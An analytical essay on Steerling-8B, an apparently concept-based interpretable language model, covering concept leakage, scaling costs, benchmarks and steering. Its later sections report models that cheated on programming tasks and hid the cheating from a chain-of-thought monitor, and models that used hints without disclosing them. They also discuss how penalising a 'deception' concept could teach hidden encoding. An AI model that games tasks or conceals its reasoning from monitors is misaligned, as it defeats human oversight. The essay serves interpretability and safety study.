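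A small experiment suggests that this replacement matters. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens promoted by each concept fitted its label. When the team kept using true labels half the time, the average rating reached about 3.7. When they phased the labels out early, it stopped rising near 2.6. The team did phase out the labels in the last part of Steerling-8B's main training, and the rating was still 3.77.

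But this rating measures a concept's effect on the output, not what activates it. A "sports" concept could promote sports words and still score higher whenever a text was about men. Guide Labs reports that the model detects supervised concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, but the bird models showed that even accurate concept scores can leak information about other things.

Madsen and colleagues report no direct test for leakage, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could check whether the model's scores predict the gender of the people in a text better than the true labels do. They could also change "he" to "she" in a match report and see whether the "sports" score changed. The model's weights are public, so outsiders could run both tests.

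Instruction training may cause leakage because, without the true labels, it resembles the joint training that caused the worst leakage in the knee X-ray models. It also increased the overlap between supervised and discovered concepts, from 1.5 to 2.9 on the team's measure. The team suspects that concepts appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text.

### What the concepts cost as models grow

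Madsen and colleagues mainly claim that the penalty for making models readable doesn't grow as models get larger. To test this, they trained four families of models: one that wrote text token by token, one that used diffusion, and two that added concepts to these designs.

Concepts take up a smaller share of a model's parameters as the model grows, provided the list of concepts stays the same length. They make up 89% of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters and 4% in Steerling-8B, and they would make up less than 1% in a frontier model. However, a frontier model might need a longer list, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling-8B's width, a million supervised concepts stored in the present way would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the entire model. The compressed storage already used for discovered concepts would greatly reduce this.

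The effect on performance is harder to measure. The team fitted curves of the form

lowest loss = constant × computing power^exponent

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. By these fits, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 13% in ordinary token-by-token models and 15% in those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%.

Madsen and colleagues sensibly don't take this literally, as evidence that concepts help more and more as models grow. The smallest models have so many concept parameters that they do unusually badly, which makes the improvement look steeper. The team concludes that concepts impose a small, fixed offset. The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they can't establish that the penalty is constant, because the smallest models distort the curves.

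The paper describes the range of computing power as three orders of magnitude, but the small models used to fit the curves span only a 50-fold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them, with no models in between, and there is no equivalent model without concepts to compare it with. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast over such a distance, but it doesn't show what the loss would have been without concepts.

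One setback during training shows why the distance is a concern. A schedule that masked more of the text as training went on had done slightly better in small tests. In the full run, however, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, and the team needed another 150 billion tokens of training to repair the damage.

The readability measures also improved with scale. Larger models detected concepts more accurately, kept supervised and discovered concepts further apart, sent more of each prediction through concepts, and had concepts whose promoted tokens fitted their labels better. Detection accuracy had stayed flat with scale in the earlier design that Ismail and colleagues tested. The trend is encouraging, since SoLU's readability got worse with scale. But training directly rewards the first three properties, so the gains show that larger models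 meet their training targets better. Nobody has measured whether people understand these larger models better.

### Within 10 per cent of which models?

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They report that its performance is within about 10% of those models' average. The instruction-trained version is much further behind.

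| Model | Base version, average of 7 tests | Instruction-trained version, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores 11% below the other models' average of 57.8, and the instruction-trained version scores 26% below their average of 45.4. LLaDA, which may be the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, is well ahead in both columns.

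Some of the gap must come from Steerling-8B's smaller training budget, and its main training also included little mathematics and code. Nobody knows how much comes from the concepts. Beating LLaMA2 is impressive for a model with this many constraints. But the models it was compared with came out between 2023 and 2025, and all of them are far below today's frontier. Steerling-8B can also process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, which is a few thousand words.

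### What the last step leaves out

The model scores the concepts after all 32 transformer layers, when nearly all its computation is done. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept list might show that something like "Texas cities" contributed to "Austin". It wouldn't show whether the model first identified the state and then its capital, or had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. A wrong concept score is just as hard to trace. If "tenancy law" scores high for a text about gardening, the cause is somewhere in the layers nobody can read.

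Madsen and colleagues claim to answer three questions about an output: which words in the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts are similar. They don't claim total transparency, and only the answer about concepts is an exact sum.

The model uses integrated gradients to relate its output to the prompt. This method gradually changes a word from a mask to its real value and adds up the output's sensitivity along the way. A mask is a better starting point than a row of zeros because the model was trained on masks, but the points in between are still unlike anything in its training. Software searches the training texts for similar passages, though the team is careful not to claim that those passages caused the output.

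The concepts are also mostly topics. Science alone accounts for 38% of them, and only about eight labels concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. Even a reliable "deception" label would need careful interpretation, because it would come from passages about deception, and a model can write about deception honestly or lie while writing about something else.

People can use the readable layer without understanding everything beneath it by turning concepts up or down. Morishige asked the model what matters most when renting an apartment, and it wrote about location and nearby schools. With the tenancy law concept turned up, it wrote about eviction. At higher strengths, the text broke down into repeated words.

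Madsen and colleagues found that, before special training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team pushed the model towards them. The training improved the results, and the model then scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of expressing the concept and writing well. The earlier version had scored 1.156 when the concept was described in the prompt instead.

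Reducing a concept's influence can also have odd side effects. When the team subtracted a concept for academic publishing from the output scores, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. The team fixed this by reducing the scores of only the words that the concept had raised.

### Does training reward the look of interpretability?

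A LessWrong forum user raised a more basic objection in a post about the release of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs trains the model so that its scores match the labels. The user compared this to "the most forbidden technique", AI safety researchers' term for training a model on the output of the tool meant for inspecting it. Such training may produce a model that does well on the tool's measures but makes its decisions in some other way. The user worried that Steerling-8B might look interpretable even if the displayed concepts had no effect on its decisions.

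The best reply to this objection is that the last step rules out its strongest version, because removing a concept's contribution changes the logit by exactly that amount. The labels also describe ordinary text, and training the model to recognise passages about tenancy law does not reward it for concealing anything about tenancy law. The technique is most dangerous when training penalises a model for what the tool is meant to detect.

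That reply doesn't settle what the scores mean, since they may still leak. The residual and the 101,196 discovered concepts can also carry a lot of information that the supervised concepts don't show. The objection is therefore wrong about whether the concepts affect the output, but it may be right about how much they reveal.

The problem would become more serious if developers adopted a suggestion from Madsen and colleagues that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to decide as well as for what it writes. If a developer penalised a "deception" concept, the model could learn to be honest, or it could learn to carry the same information in unlabelled concepts. The concept's score would fall in both cases, so the developer would need a test that played no part in the training to tell them apart.

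### The readable reasoning that frontier models already have

Many frontier models already write out their reasoning in readable text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Although this text isn't a layer, it is part of the computation, because the model processes its earlier words as it generates the next ones. It can also describe steps and plans, which a list of topics can't.

A model's chain of thought may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. Models often changed their answer to match the hint, then wrote out reasoning that didn't mention it. Madsen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, argue that chains of thought fail their conditions for explanations because nothing in ordinary training ties the written reasons to the computation that produces the answer.

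Still, a written chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. When a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write at least some of them down, which makes its real reasoning harder to hide. Using a hint requires no intermediate steps, so the experiment with hints tested the case where a model can most easily leave something out.

Training pressure is a greater threat. In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported on a model that cheated on programming tasks and whose chain of thought described the cheating. When they used a monitor's assessment of this reasoning as a training signal, putting strong pressure on the model to stop writing about cheating, it kept cheating but wrote about it less. The LessWrong user feared the same failure for concepts. This result is the best argument against penalising a "deception" score.

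That year, Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the chance to monitor chains of thought fragile and urged developers to check how their training decisions affect it. The legibility of these chains is a by-product of training models to reason in words, so a change made for speed or accuracy could unintentionally remove it.

### Other designs, and what the laboratories prefer

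Steerling-8B isn't the only way to build a readable language model. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues sorts the attempts by five design principles:

- **functional transparency:** using calculations that people can follow
- **concept alignment:** tying parts of the model to named concepts, as Steerling-8B does
- **representational decomposability:** splitting what the model represents into separate pieces
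- **explicit modularization:** giving different jobs to different modules
- **latent sparsity:** keeping only a few parts active or connected.

Madsen and colleagues discuss two smaller related models. Backpack language models give each word a set of vectors for its different senses and build predictions from those. PRISM builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each linked to a group of similar training examples. Prototype Transformer, also from 2026, replaces attention with learned prototypes through which words exchange information, so the readable parts would be involved in the network's internal processing as well as the final sum. None of these models has been tested at anything like frontier scale.

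The leading laboratories have mostly chosen to study ordinary models after training. Anthropic moved from SoLU to dictionary learning, and OpenAI's team doesn't expect its weight-sparse models to reach the frontier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results, but it turned to other ways of studying trained models rather than new architectures.

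*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire in November, reports that neurons in ordinary language models are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. If that holds up, developers have less to gain from redesigning models to be interpretable, because ordinary models already have much of the structure a redesign would add.

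### What would adoption cost?

Adding a concept layer seems to take little computing power, and almost none compared with weight-sparse training. For Steerling-8B, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens meant running a 0.6-billion-parameter model over all of them. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this took between 2% and 3% of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B, not counting the language models that wrote and judged the tags.

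The larger drawbacks are harder to measure. A laboratory would have to choose the concepts before its main training run and start from scratch, because Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from adding concepts to a finished model. The concepts also worked in token-by-token models, so the laboratory wouldn't have to switch to diffusion, but without diffusion it would lose the trained mask that makes the test of prompt words fair. Software for running models would also need changes. Morishige couldn't use the standard packages and got 1.5 to 3 tokens a second, although on a chip that the software didn't officially support.

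To reason and work as agents, frontier models depend on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results over many attempts. Steerling-8B's training stopped before that stage, after ordinary instruction examples. Nobody knows whether the scores would keep their meanings through months of such training. A laboratory could test this fairly cheaply by training two mid-sized models, one with concepts and one without, putting both through reinforcement learning, and checking the scores for leakage before and after.
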